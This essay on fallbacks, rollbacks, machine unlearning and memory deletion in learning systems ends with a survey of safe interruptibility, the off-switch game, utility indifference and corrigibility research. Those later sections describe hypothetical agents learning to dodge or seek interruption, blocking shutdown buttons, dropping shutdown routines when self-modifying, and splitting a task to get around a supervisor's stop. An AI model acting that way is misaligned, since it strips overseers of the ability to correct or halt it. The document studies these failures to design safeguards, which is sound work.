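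The trigger for switching to a fallback can be more sensitive than the trigger for a full shutdown. A detector whose alarms are false 99 times out of 100 would be useless for deciding when to take a chatbot offline, but it might be acceptable for deciding when to display a helpline number, because a person who doesn't need the number loses very little by seeing it.

### Systems without a simple controller

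Simplex was designed for machines whose movements follow known equations. No equation describes what a refused borrower or a frightened chatbot user does next, so nobody can calculate the recoverable set. Many systems also lack a simple controller to fall back on. Companies use language models largely because nobody could write a simple program to do the same work. On this view, run-time assurance suits aircraft but has little to offer most of the systems people now want to control.

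The objection holds for complete guarantees, but an engineer can often guarantee something narrower. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. A few lines of code outside the agent can add up the day's payments and block any that would take the total above €5,000. Someone can verify those lines in an afternoon, and the limit will hold however the agent changes, as long as the agent can't edit the code. The limit caps a day's losses at €5,000 but doesn't ensure that the payments are sensible.

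Engineers can also enlarge the recoverable set by making actions easier to undo. If the bank holds each payment for 24 hours, an employee who notices a fault within a day can cancel every payment the agent has made since the fault began. A coding agent can move files to an archive instead of deleting them. These measures make the system slower and somewhat more expensive, and they don't help with actions that take effect at once, such as telling a customer something false about her medicine.

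Another option is to learn the missing model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* describes a way to do this when nobody has written down the environment's rules in advance, which weakens the claim that a shield always needs a finished model to start from. But a model learned from experience is least reliable for events that have not happened yet, and a fallback is often needed for exactly those events. Dynamic shielding may therefore prevent many accidents without supporting the kind of proof that Simplex relies on.

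The fallback may also do much less than the original system. An AI research assistant can stop and save its work. A lender can pass applications to its staff, if it has kept enough people who still know how to assess a loan.

In some uses, an error will be irreversible, nobody will be able to state a limit that would prevent it, and neither people nor a simpler system could take over in time. Engineers cannot fulfil a disabling clause for these uses. The learning should then happen away from real users, and it is fair to ask whether the system should be in use at all.

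For most other systems, companies already have last month's version of the same model as a fallback. It is neither simple nor verified, and it may share the fault, but people have watched it work.

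## Reverting to an earlier version and removing what was learned

A lender that saved last month's version of its model may be able to restore it within minutes. But the restored model may learn the same fault again, and the people the faulty version refused a loan still don't have one. After a breach, the lender may need to do four things, and each is possible only if it prepared beforehand.

| Operation | Result | What the lender needs in advance |
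|---|---|---|
| Stop further learning | No new changes, but the existing fault stays | A switch for the retraining that leaves lending decisions running |
| Restore an earlier version | Everything learned since then disappears, good and bad | A dated copy of everything that affects decisions |
| Remove one learned behaviour | The fault disappears and the rest stays | A record of which data caused which change, or a model with separable parts |
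| Repair effects already caused | Wrongly refused people get a new decision or compensation | A log of every decision and the version that made it |

### What has to go back together

Suppose the lender notices in week 14 that its model is marking down applicants from three postcodes. It scores the same saved applications with each weekly copy of the model and finds that the fault first appears in week 9. The fault arose because a payment company had recorded on-time instalments from those postcodes as missed.

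The lender therefore wants to return to the week 8 version. Storing earlier versions is rarely difficult, even for much larger models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes, so a year of weekly copies fits on one large disk. Reverting is harder because other things besides the weights have changed since week 8.

| Component | Change since week 8 | What happens if the lender leaves it alone |
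|---|---|---|
| Weights | Lower scores for three postcodes | The unfair refusals continue |
| Memory | An assistant that briefs loan officers has noted that people in these areas often default | Officers go on reading the warning |
| Data queue | The false records are waiting for the next retraining | The model learns the fault again |
| Thresholds | The lender cut the pass mark from 70% to 64% because refusals had risen | The old model approves people it rates as too risky |
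| Connected software | The application form now sends monthly income instead of yearly | Everyone seems to earn a twelfth of their real income |

The data queue is easy to forget because it has no effect until the next retraining. Suppose the lender restores only the weights. In the week 8 model, one of the three postcodes has a weight of 0, and a typical applicant from there has an estimated 80% chance of repaying. The queue contains ten loans from that postcode that look like defaults but aren't. With a step size of 0.1, the first one changes the weight to

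0 − 0.1 × (0.8 − 0) = −0.08

If the other weights stay fixed, the postcode's weight is −0.74 after all ten loans, and the same applicant's estimated chance of repaying is 66%. That is below the original pass mark of 70%, so a single Sunday night's update has undone the rollback. If the lender corrects the ten records first, the weight rises to 0.19 and the estimate to 83%.

The lender could instead restore the week 8 version of the queue, but would lose six weeks of accurate records along with the ten false ones. Correcting the false records is better if the lender knows which ones they are.

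Some changes should survive a rollback. If a lender restores its week 8 copy, it has to keep a security fix made in week 10. If a customer had her data erased in week 10, the lender has to erase it again, because the week 8 copy still contains it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a deletion also has to cover snapshots that can bring the deleted information back. A lender that keeps old copies for rollback should therefore keep a list of later erasures and repeat them after every restore.

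### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital made a trading fault worse by removing its newest software. Knight's program did not learn, but the owner of a learning system could easily make the same mistake. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

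The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which then had no way to stop sending orders.

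In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the same flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

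While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the old software, in which the flag activated Power Peg, but orders were still arriving with the flag set for its new purpose, so more of them activated Power Peg. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

The SEC found that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have been much safer than trying to repair it while it was still trading.

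### Keeping the way back open

The old code at Knight had been harmless for years only because nothing activated it. The lender's week 8 model may likewise have worked well in week 8 and still fail in week 14, so the lender should test it on current applications before restoring it. If the application form now sends monthly income, the model will refuse almost everyone in the test, and the lender can fix the form first. The lender can also practise every month by restoring the previous month's version on a separate computer.

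In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply safety methods from other industries to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. One hazard they list is a deployment so dependent on the AI system that nobody can safely roll the system back or shut it down. Their design requirement is that no such dependency exist "at any point during operation". If one appears, the company must restore its ability to roll back and shut down the system before the system takes any more safety-relevant actions.

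These dependencies can build up without anyone deciding to create them. Suppose the lender's March model starts giving a reason for each refusal, and the program that writes refusal letters comes to rely on those reasons. The February model gives no reasons, so restoring it would stop the letters. The lender could keep the old letter program working, or connect anything to a new feature only after testing it with the previous model. Dismissing the loan officers would create a similar dependency, because nobody could take over the applications during a shutdown.

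If a dependency has already prevented a shutdown and caused losses, Carlucci and colleagues call for stopping the system by other means, such as cutting its network connection or revoking its passwords, and for redesigning it before anyone deploys it again. They worked from public documents rather than company records, so their analysis shows that the hazard is plausible but not how common it is. Still, the requirement is easy to check, since a monthly rehearsal would reveal most such dependencies.

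### Detachable adapters

A rollback to week 8 also removes six weeks of useful learning. The lender could avoid some of that loss by storing new learning separately from the original weights, in an adapter that it can detach. In the common type called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a layer with weights W calculates

y = Wx + BAx

where x is the layer's input and y its output. Training changes only the small matrices A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while a typical adapter might contain 65,536. Detaching the adapter removes BAx and restores the original output exactly, as long as W never changed.

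One adapter for everything learned since January would be no more selective than a rollback to January. Monthly adapters would be more selective, but each one depends on those before it. Suppose the March adapter lowers a postcode's weight by 0.74 because of the false records. Accurate records in April partly correct the mistake, so the April adapter raises the weight by 0.50. If the lender detaches only the March adapter, the April increase remains with no error to offset, and the model unfairly favours that postcode. To prevent this, the lender would have to retrain the April adapter.

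Adapters that people train independently can also interfere with each other. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that performance generally fell when they used more than one adapter at a time. Detaching an adapter does not delete it, so anyone who still has the file can attach it again. This is convenient after a false alarm but dangerous if the adapter contains something harmful.

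### Deleting memories by source

An agent's notes seem easier to remove than weights because each note is a separate entry. But agents also summarise their notes, draw lessons from them and copy them elsewhere. Xu and colleagues define everything that a deletion has to cover as

Closure = Seed ∪ Descendants ∪ Restore

The seed is the original information, and the descendants are whatever the system derived from it. The last term covers anything that could bring the information back, such as a backup. In the paper's example, a user's old address passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a stored answer. Deleting the record leaves the copies in the summary and the answer in use.

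In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives when an agent's memory is deleted. They gave an agent an invented secret, deleted the original memory and asked about the secret. To rule out lucky guesses, they also asked a matching agent that had never received it. In their main test, a single question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two thirds of cases and never from the second. When they instead deleted everything derived from the original memory, they recovered no secrets in the settings where recovery had worked before.

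*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) describes increasingly thorough deletion methods, from removing only the original record to cleaning every level of memory. Xu and colleagues report results from an audit that involved planting secrets in 50 long conversation histories. A score of 0 means the researchers recovered nothing.

| What the researchers deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
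|---|---|---|
| Original record only | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Original record, then rewrote the summaries | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Every copy | 0 | 0 |

Finding every copy requires a record of where each entry came from, known as its *provenance*. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) presents a memory system called DeLLM that stores provenance as a graph linking entries to their sources. A designer has to build this record in from the start, because it is hard to work out later which old conversations produced a particular lesson.

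Tracking provenance doesn't help when the same information is also in messages that weren't derived from the deleted one. For example, a user may ask an agent to forget that she is pregnant, while her questions about prenatal vitamins and maternity leave remain in its memory. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 456 such secrets, marking every message in long conversations that could give each one away. Even after ten further messages chosen by a language model were deleted, 39% to 76% of the information was still recoverable by their measure. The good results in *AfterDeleteBench* are consistent with this, because the aim there was to trace what came from one original memory.

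These experiments mostly tested whether an agent could still reveal a fact. A bad habit is probably harder to remove, since it has no exact wording to search for. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) includes "reflected lessons" among the places where unwanted information can survive. The customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds for high ratings could keep a general lesson about pleasing customers even after its owner deletes the record of the refund. After the deletion, the owner should repeat the original refund requests and check what the agent does.

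### Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model's weights. Let D be the training data, F the part to remove and A the training method. Exact unlearning must produce the same models with the same probabilities as A(D \ F), which is training from scratch without F. The lender can retrain this way because its model is small and takes only one night to train. Retraining a large language model every time someone found a fault would be far too expensive.

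Developers therefore use approximations. Many methods adjust the existing weights to make the following total as small as possible:

λ₁ × forget loss + λ₂ × retain loss + γ × distance from the old weights

The forget loss is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss is high if the model gets worse at everything else. The last term discourages large changes, and the numbers λ₁, λ₂ and γ set the balance between the terms. In the simplest version, the program runs ordinary training in reverse on F, so that the model gets worse at predicting F.

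Removing what a model has learned can work fairly well on the immediate test. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with ToolDelete, a method that removes a model's learned ability to use certain tools. After the researchers removed a fifth of the tools, the model's score on tasks that needed them fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the other tools barely changed. In another experiment, on medical questions, researchers deleted 100 items from both a model's weights and its memory. The memory no longer returned any of them, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge, so the figure doesn't prove that the unlearning failed, but it does show that an empty memory search is poor evidence that a system can no longer use what it learned.

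The more serious problem is that removed knowledge often comes back quickly. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), this happens because existing methods mostly alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal states, and further training easily reverses those changes. The paper's own method targets weaker patterns and resists relearning much better. But *BLADE* (2026) reports that both its own method and a rival one still did worse after a single round of training on the forgotten data.

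Researchers call this a *relearning attack*, but in a system that learns in use it can happen without an attacker. If the lender removes a prejudice from the system's weights but leaves the false payment records in the queue, its own program will retrain the system on those records on Sunday night and restore the prejudice.

### Gradient routing

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training spreads what a model learns across its weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that confines a chosen capability to a known part of the network during training, so that developers can delete that part later. Training calculates a set of corrections to the weights, called a *gradient*, and the method controls which weights each example can correct.

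Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of the weights in each layer for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved weights changed. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

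They then trained the model on biology again and counted the steps until it was as good at biology as a normal model. For comparison, they did the same with a model after ordinary unlearning and with models that had never seen the biology articles.

| How the researchers kept biology out | Steps to recover | Biology text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 50 | 13 million |
| Training without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
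| Training without biology or related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 350 | 92 million |

Removal by gradient routing lasted seven times as long as ordinary unlearning and as long as the stricter kind of filtering, although it made training on general knowledge about 6% slower. But even models that had never seen a biology article learned biology within 350 steps. No removal method can keep a fault out permanently if the system keeps receiving the data that caused it.

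Roland and colleagues tested a related method on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They gave each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language) its own removable module. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as training a new model without that subject, and one training run replaced five. Ordinary unlearning again failed the retraining test, which reversed most of its effect.

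The modules also worked better than filtering or LoRA adapters when some labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, a model without the modules for the unwanted subjects was as good at those subjects as a normal model that had completed 60% of its training. With filtering or LoRA adapters, the figure was 85%. Once a module has started to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject seems to change mainly the same module. This would help a company that cannot label everything its system learns from.

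Neither team tested a system that learns in use, and both had to choose what to isolate before training. The lender would not have known to reserve a module for a prejudice against three postcodes. In principle, it could instead give each data supplier its own module, and delete the payment company's module when that company's records prove false. That would work only if the model's useful knowledge about repayment did not depend on the same records. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap, and they have not tested the method on models as large as today's best.

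### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete whole models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did this in 2019 in a case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected Facebook users' data. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes the order as covering any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. In 2021 the FTC gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to delete its models. Lawyers call this remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*, after the legal term for giving up unlawful gains.

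CyberScoop later counted five such cases. One was against a diet app for children, and another was against Amazon's Ring, which had to delete algorithms built from customers' videos. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, regulators and litigants have since tried to extend the remedy beyond unlawfully collected data.

The words "in whole or in part" have severe consequences for a system that keeps learning. If the lender obtained its week 9 data unlawfully, every version from week 9 onwards comes partly from that data, even if all the later data was lawful. The week 8 version does not, so the lender can start again from there if it kept a copy and a record of the data used to train it. Without that copy, it would have to start from nothing. The lender would also have to delete all the affected backups, because a later rollback could otherwise restore the unlawful model.

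The FTC may now use this remedy less. An official once called it a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy (IAPP, *Algorithm disgorgement 'significant part' of FTC's AI enforcement strategy*). But in March 2026 FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view data and algorithm deletion as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Law360's version of the article adds that he kept all options open but wanted a remedy to "actually solve the problem". Deletion solves the problem of a company profiting from data it should not have, but it does much less for someone whom the model has already treated unfairly.

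### Repairing what the model has already done

The lender made about 2,400 decisions in weeks 9 to 14. It can score those applications again with the restored week 8 model to find the people whom that model would have approved. This requires a log of every application, the model version used and the applicant's contact details. The log must be kept outside the system being rolled back, or restoring week 8 will erase the list of people the lender needs to contact.

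Some of them will still want a loan, but others will have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. Someone who borrowed €3,000 at 20% interest instead of 8%, and repaid it all after a year, paid €360 more, for which the lender can compensate her. If the lender reported the false missed payments to a credit agency, it can correct them, but it can't make other lenders forget what they have already seen. Xu and colleagues make the same point about agents, saying that compensation cannot undo the disclosure of a secret.

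An agent with wide permissions may have effects outside its model that rolling back the model would not undo. After an agent has misused excess permissions, Carlucci and colleagues would require its owner to revoke any passwords or keys it obtained, remove the accounts and services it created, and restore the settings it changed.

### Switching the learning back on

Parliament's draft left open when a "temporarily" disabled function could resume. The lender should meet four conditions, in addition to the usual tests for approving an update.

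Before turning learning back on, the lender should find the cause of the fault and confirm it. The lender can train one copy of the week 8 model on the original records and another on the corrected ones. If the fault returns only in the first copy, the false records probably caused it. If it returns in both, there is another cause, and the learning should stay off.

The lender also needs to have cleaned the data. The payment company may have made the same mistake in records beyond the ten known ones, so it should check all its records for the period. Cleaning can't fill the gap the faulty model left in the repayment records, so the lender may also need new data from those postcodes.

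The lender should then retest the trigger by replaying weeks 9 to 14 through the monitor. If the alarm still doesn't go off until week 14, another fault could do just as much harm. The lender should also repeat its stop-control drill, this time starting from the alarm, to check that the right person receives it, because Knight's 97 emails show that producing a warning is not enough.

Finally, a named person should decide whether to restart the learning, record the reasons and have the authority to stop it again. In AI companies' public safety documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand a system's use but none that could reduce it. The companies may have such a role internally, but the lender should put the powers to restart and stop the learning in writing.

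A month without the fault while learning is switched off doesn't meet any of these conditions. Retraining on false records caused the fault, so a frozen model would not have shown it again even if nobody had corrected the records.

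## Whether a learning system will accept being interrupted

The lender's credit model cannot resist its overseer. It scores the applications it receives, and it can't choose which ones people check or stop them from switching off its retraining. An agent, by contrast, chooses its own actions, and if it learns from experience, it also learns from being interrupted.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a point for each parcel, and a guard halts it whenever it cuts through a car park. Routes past the guard will earn fewer points, so the robot may learn to enter the car park from the other side. But if a halted shift counts as a completed one, the robot will do best by getting itself halted early every morning. It can learn either behaviour without understanding what a guard is.

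### Two ways to learn from a stop

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), looked for a way to stop a learner repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek being stopped. In their example, a warehouse robot can either sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it in.

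In a simplified version, carrying boxes is worth 10, sorting them is worth 7, and an interrupted trip is worth 0. The robot's owner wants it to work outside. Whether it does so depends on how it learns, and the paper compares two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), each estimating the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After every action, they move one of these numbers a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

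- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]
- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a″)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ sets how much later rewards count (in this example it is 1, so they count in full). The algorithms differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest-rated action available in s′, whether or not the robot takes it, while Sarsa uses a″, the action the robot takes next.

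The robot gets no reward for going outside. Once there, it can carry boxes for a reward of 10 or return for a reward of 0, and an interruption forces it to return.

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Target for "go outside" on a dry day | 10 | 10 |
| Target for "go outside" on a rainy day | 10, because carrying was still the best action available | 0, the value of the forced return |
| Long-run value of going outside | 10 | 5 |
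| Value of sorting boxes | 7 | 7 |
| Where the robot prefers to work | Outside | Inside |

The change can come quickly. Suppose the Sarsa robot starts with the correct estimate of 10, α is 0.1, and it rains on every other trip, beginning with the first. The fifth interruption brings the estimate down to 6.6, and from then on the robot prefers to stay inside.

Orseau and Armstrong also give a simple repair for Sarsa, which they call Safe-Sarsa. When someone interrupts the robot, the program ignores the forced action and instead draws an action from the robot's own policy. On a rainy day this will usually be "carry boxes", so the target is 10 again.

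Q-learning ignores the interruption only because the stop is a forced action. If the robot chose to carry boxes and a person then picked it up, the table would record that carrying boxes sometimes earns 0. The estimate for carrying would fall to 5, and the Q-learning robot would stay inside too. Engineers therefore have to consider how the robot records a stop as well as which algorithm it uses.

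### What the theorem requires

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa have this property under several conditions. The number of situations must be finite, and the learner must be able to get from any one to any other, which rules out mistakes it can't recover from. Rewards must stay within limits. The learning rate α must shrink over time, but slowly enough that new experience still affects what it learns. The learner must also keep trying every action in every situation, while increasingly choosing the actions it rates best.

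Interruptions can prevent that last condition from holding. If a person always stops the robot at the door, it never learns what outdoor work is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore cap the probability that a press of the button takes effect, and raise the cap towards 1 over time. In one version, the cap is 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation. A press could fail 10% of the time on the hundredth visit and 1% on the ten-thousandth. Holding the button down helps, because the program randomly decides again at every step whether to obey, but beside a busy road even one step's delay may be too long. The schedule is meant for the worst case, in which someone constantly tries to stop the robot, so the cap could probably rise much faster in ordinary use.

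The same paper proves a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could build such an agent, but the proof is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable learner must resist interruption.

A drawback of safe interruptibility is that the agent learns nothing from being stopped. The Q-learning robot will go out in the rain again tomorrow. This is fine when the reward is right and the weather is the problem, as Orseau and Armstrong assume. But if an overseer stops a safely interruptible customer-service agent for granting unjustified refunds, it will grant them again when she lets it resume. To prevent this, she still has to correct the reward or the records that taught it to grant them.

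This kind of safety survives further learning better than most because it comes from the learning rule, not from anything the robot has learned. It can disappear if the owner changes that rule. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether *policy-search* methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values, could easily be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly train language models with such methods.

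An agent with an external memory may have no fixed rule for learning from being stopped. Suppose it keeps two notes: "Exported the whole customer list: supervisor stopped the task" and "Exported the list in ten parts: task completed". The next time it needs the list, it will probably export it in ten parts. Deleting the note about the stop would not help much, because the note about the workaround comes from a task that nobody interrupted and would remain in memory.

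### When one system learns from another's stops

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that safe learners can become unsafe together. In their example, two self-driving cars travel along a narrow road, with Adam's in front of Bob's. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses some for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, taking a small penalty to avoid the delay. Adam can still brake, but he is afraid to when there is snow on the road.

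Bob never interrupts his own car, so a safeguard that deals only with a car's own interruptions does not address the problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that, for a given situation and set of actions, what each learner learns from an experience not depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learning meets this condition if every learner can observe what all the others did. Q-learning can fail even in very simple games if each learner observes only its own actions, because a learner then treats another's forced behaviour as its normal behaviour.

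Their solution is to send a signal whenever a learner is interrupted and to remove those moments from the training data. They prove that this works in their setting. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted experience is likely to introduce a bias, so an engineer shouldn't assume the proof covers a different system. It may also be hard to get cars from rival manufacturers to share the signal.

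### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps a learner from taking account of interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, tries to give a machine a positive reason to allow them. The machine has an action in mind and three choices: it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The argument for waiting has three premises:

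1. The machine's only aim is to do what the person wants.
2. It is uncertain whether the proposed action is what the person wants.
3. The person knows, and will switch the machine off if and only if the action would be harmful.

Let U be the action's value to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the probabilities the machine assigns to its possible values. Waiting for the person to decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person will switch the machine off if U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting at once or switching off.

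Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old files. It estimates a 60% chance that deleting them is worth 10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that she needs them, in which case deleting them is worth −10. Deleting them at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for the owner to decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stop the deletion if she needs the files. Letting her stop it therefore raises the expected value by 4.

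This result is attractive because cooperating serves the machine's own aim, so nobody has to force it. But the gain from waiting depends on uncertainty, which learning reduces. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, and at 100% the gain is zero.

Suppose the owner also makes mistakes, giving the wrong answer 20% of the time. At 60% confidence, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is still better than the 2 from acting at once. After some months of learning, the agent is 90% confident. Now waiting is worth 7 and acting at once is worth 8, so the agent deletes the files without asking. With equal stakes like these, the agent waits only while it is more likely to be wrong than the owner is. The original paper made particular assumptions about the machine's beliefs and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)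 works out the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

This behaviour can be defended when the agent's confidence is justified. If the agent is right 90% of the time and the owner only 80%, fewer files will be lost by mistake when the agent decides. But an off switch exists mainly for cases in which the agent's confidence is not justified.

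*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection precise with scenarios in which a programming error in the machine's model of rewards removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory of machines that learn what a person wants while helping her.) For example, suppose a scheduling agent considers only two hypotheses, that its owner wants cheap deliveries or that she wants fast ones, but she also wants her drivers to sleep. When she tries to shut the agent down because the drivers are exhausted, it concludes that she is making a mistake, because the schedule looks excellent under both hypotheses. More evidence can't correct this, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

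Carey therefore wants machines to follow shutdown commands even if their model of what people want is wrong. Shutdown would rest on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. As in the Simplex architecture, shutdown would then keep working however much the rest of the system learned, provided the learning component could not alter the module.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already set a more demanding standard than leaving an off switch alone. It defines a *corrigible* system as one that tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, including by altering it or turning it off. Such a system must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or report them, and any new system it builds must also be corrigible.

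By default, a capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it usually achieves less of the goal when it is off. A reward for shutting down could offset this, but its size is hard to get right. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 to a machine, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. A reward below 10 gives the machine a reason to prevent the press, while a reward above 10 gives it a reason to get the button pressed.

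- If shutting down on command is worth 2, the machine expects 6 on average. By spending 1 to block the button it can get 9, so it blocks the button.
- If shutting down is worth 15, it expects 12.5. By spending 1 to make sure someone presses the button it can get 14, so it might misbehave in order to be switched off.
- If shutting down is worth exactly 10, it gains nothing either way.

The balance at 10 does not last. If the work goes unexpectedly well and becomes worth 20, the machine again has a reason to block the button.

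#### Utility indifference

Utility indifference keeps the balance by continually adjusting the reward. Armstrong (2010) introduced the method in *Utility indifference* with the example of a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An intelligent AI would try to take control of the explosives or the guard, unless it was indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

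Soares and colleagues analyse a version with two payoffs: Uₙ for normal work and Uₛ for shutting down properly. If someone presses the button, the machine receives Uₛ plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press; a] − E[Uₛ | press; a]

The correction makes the machine's average payoff the same whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. It can be proved that the machine will then shut down when told to and will not give up any of its normal payoff to change the chance of a press.

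Unfortunately, it also won't give up anything to keep the button working. In one of their examples, a machine writing control software for heavy construction equipment must decide whether to make the equipment stop too when someone presses the button. Suppose writing the stop routine counts as −0.01, and equipment that keeps running after a press counts as −1,000.

| | With the stop routine | Without it |
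|---|---|---|
| Normal payoff, if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown payoff, if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 9.99 | 10 |

The correction cancels the penalty completely, so the machine saves the 0.01 and leaves the routine out. It would do the same if the penalty were a million.

This defect is serious in a system that changes itself. A model that can edit its own weights could drop its shutdown behaviour in any update that made its work slightly faster, and the update would be an improvement by its own measure. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, lists as its first requirement for a good switch that the AI's goals favour keeping the switch even when the AI can modify itself. Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but makes the machine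 act as if it held false beliefs, so that it takes bad gambles.

The version they analyse also gives the machine a reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[Uₙ | no press] is 10, and the correction gives the machine 10 on tails as well. The machine therefore builds the arm, because it gets 10 either way. A more powerful machine might arrange to be shut down after every bad outcome, possibly by doing something so destructive that people press the button.

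#### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends the opposite approach, building an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone, and the shutdown would warn people that it had acquired dangerous abilities. Soares and colleagues raised the worry that such a system would threaten or manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein considers this less serious than it looks, because a system with access to its own switch would use it. But an owner who wants the system to do any work must keep the switch out of easy reach, and the worry remains for a system that cannot reach its switch.

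### Newer proposals

Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their conditions, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon the usual assumption that the machine maximises a single number. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since pursued this idea. He proved that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent a shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more.

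Thornley proposes dropping one of those conditions, the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Many people can't say whether they would rather be a doctor or a musician, and an extra €100 a year for the doctor wouldn't settle it. They aren't exactly indifferent, because then even €1 would be enough. Thornley wants an agent to lack a preference in this way between any two outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. Among outcomes of the same length, it would still prefer those in which it does better work. It would therefore work well for as long as it runs, but wouldn't give anything up to run for longer.

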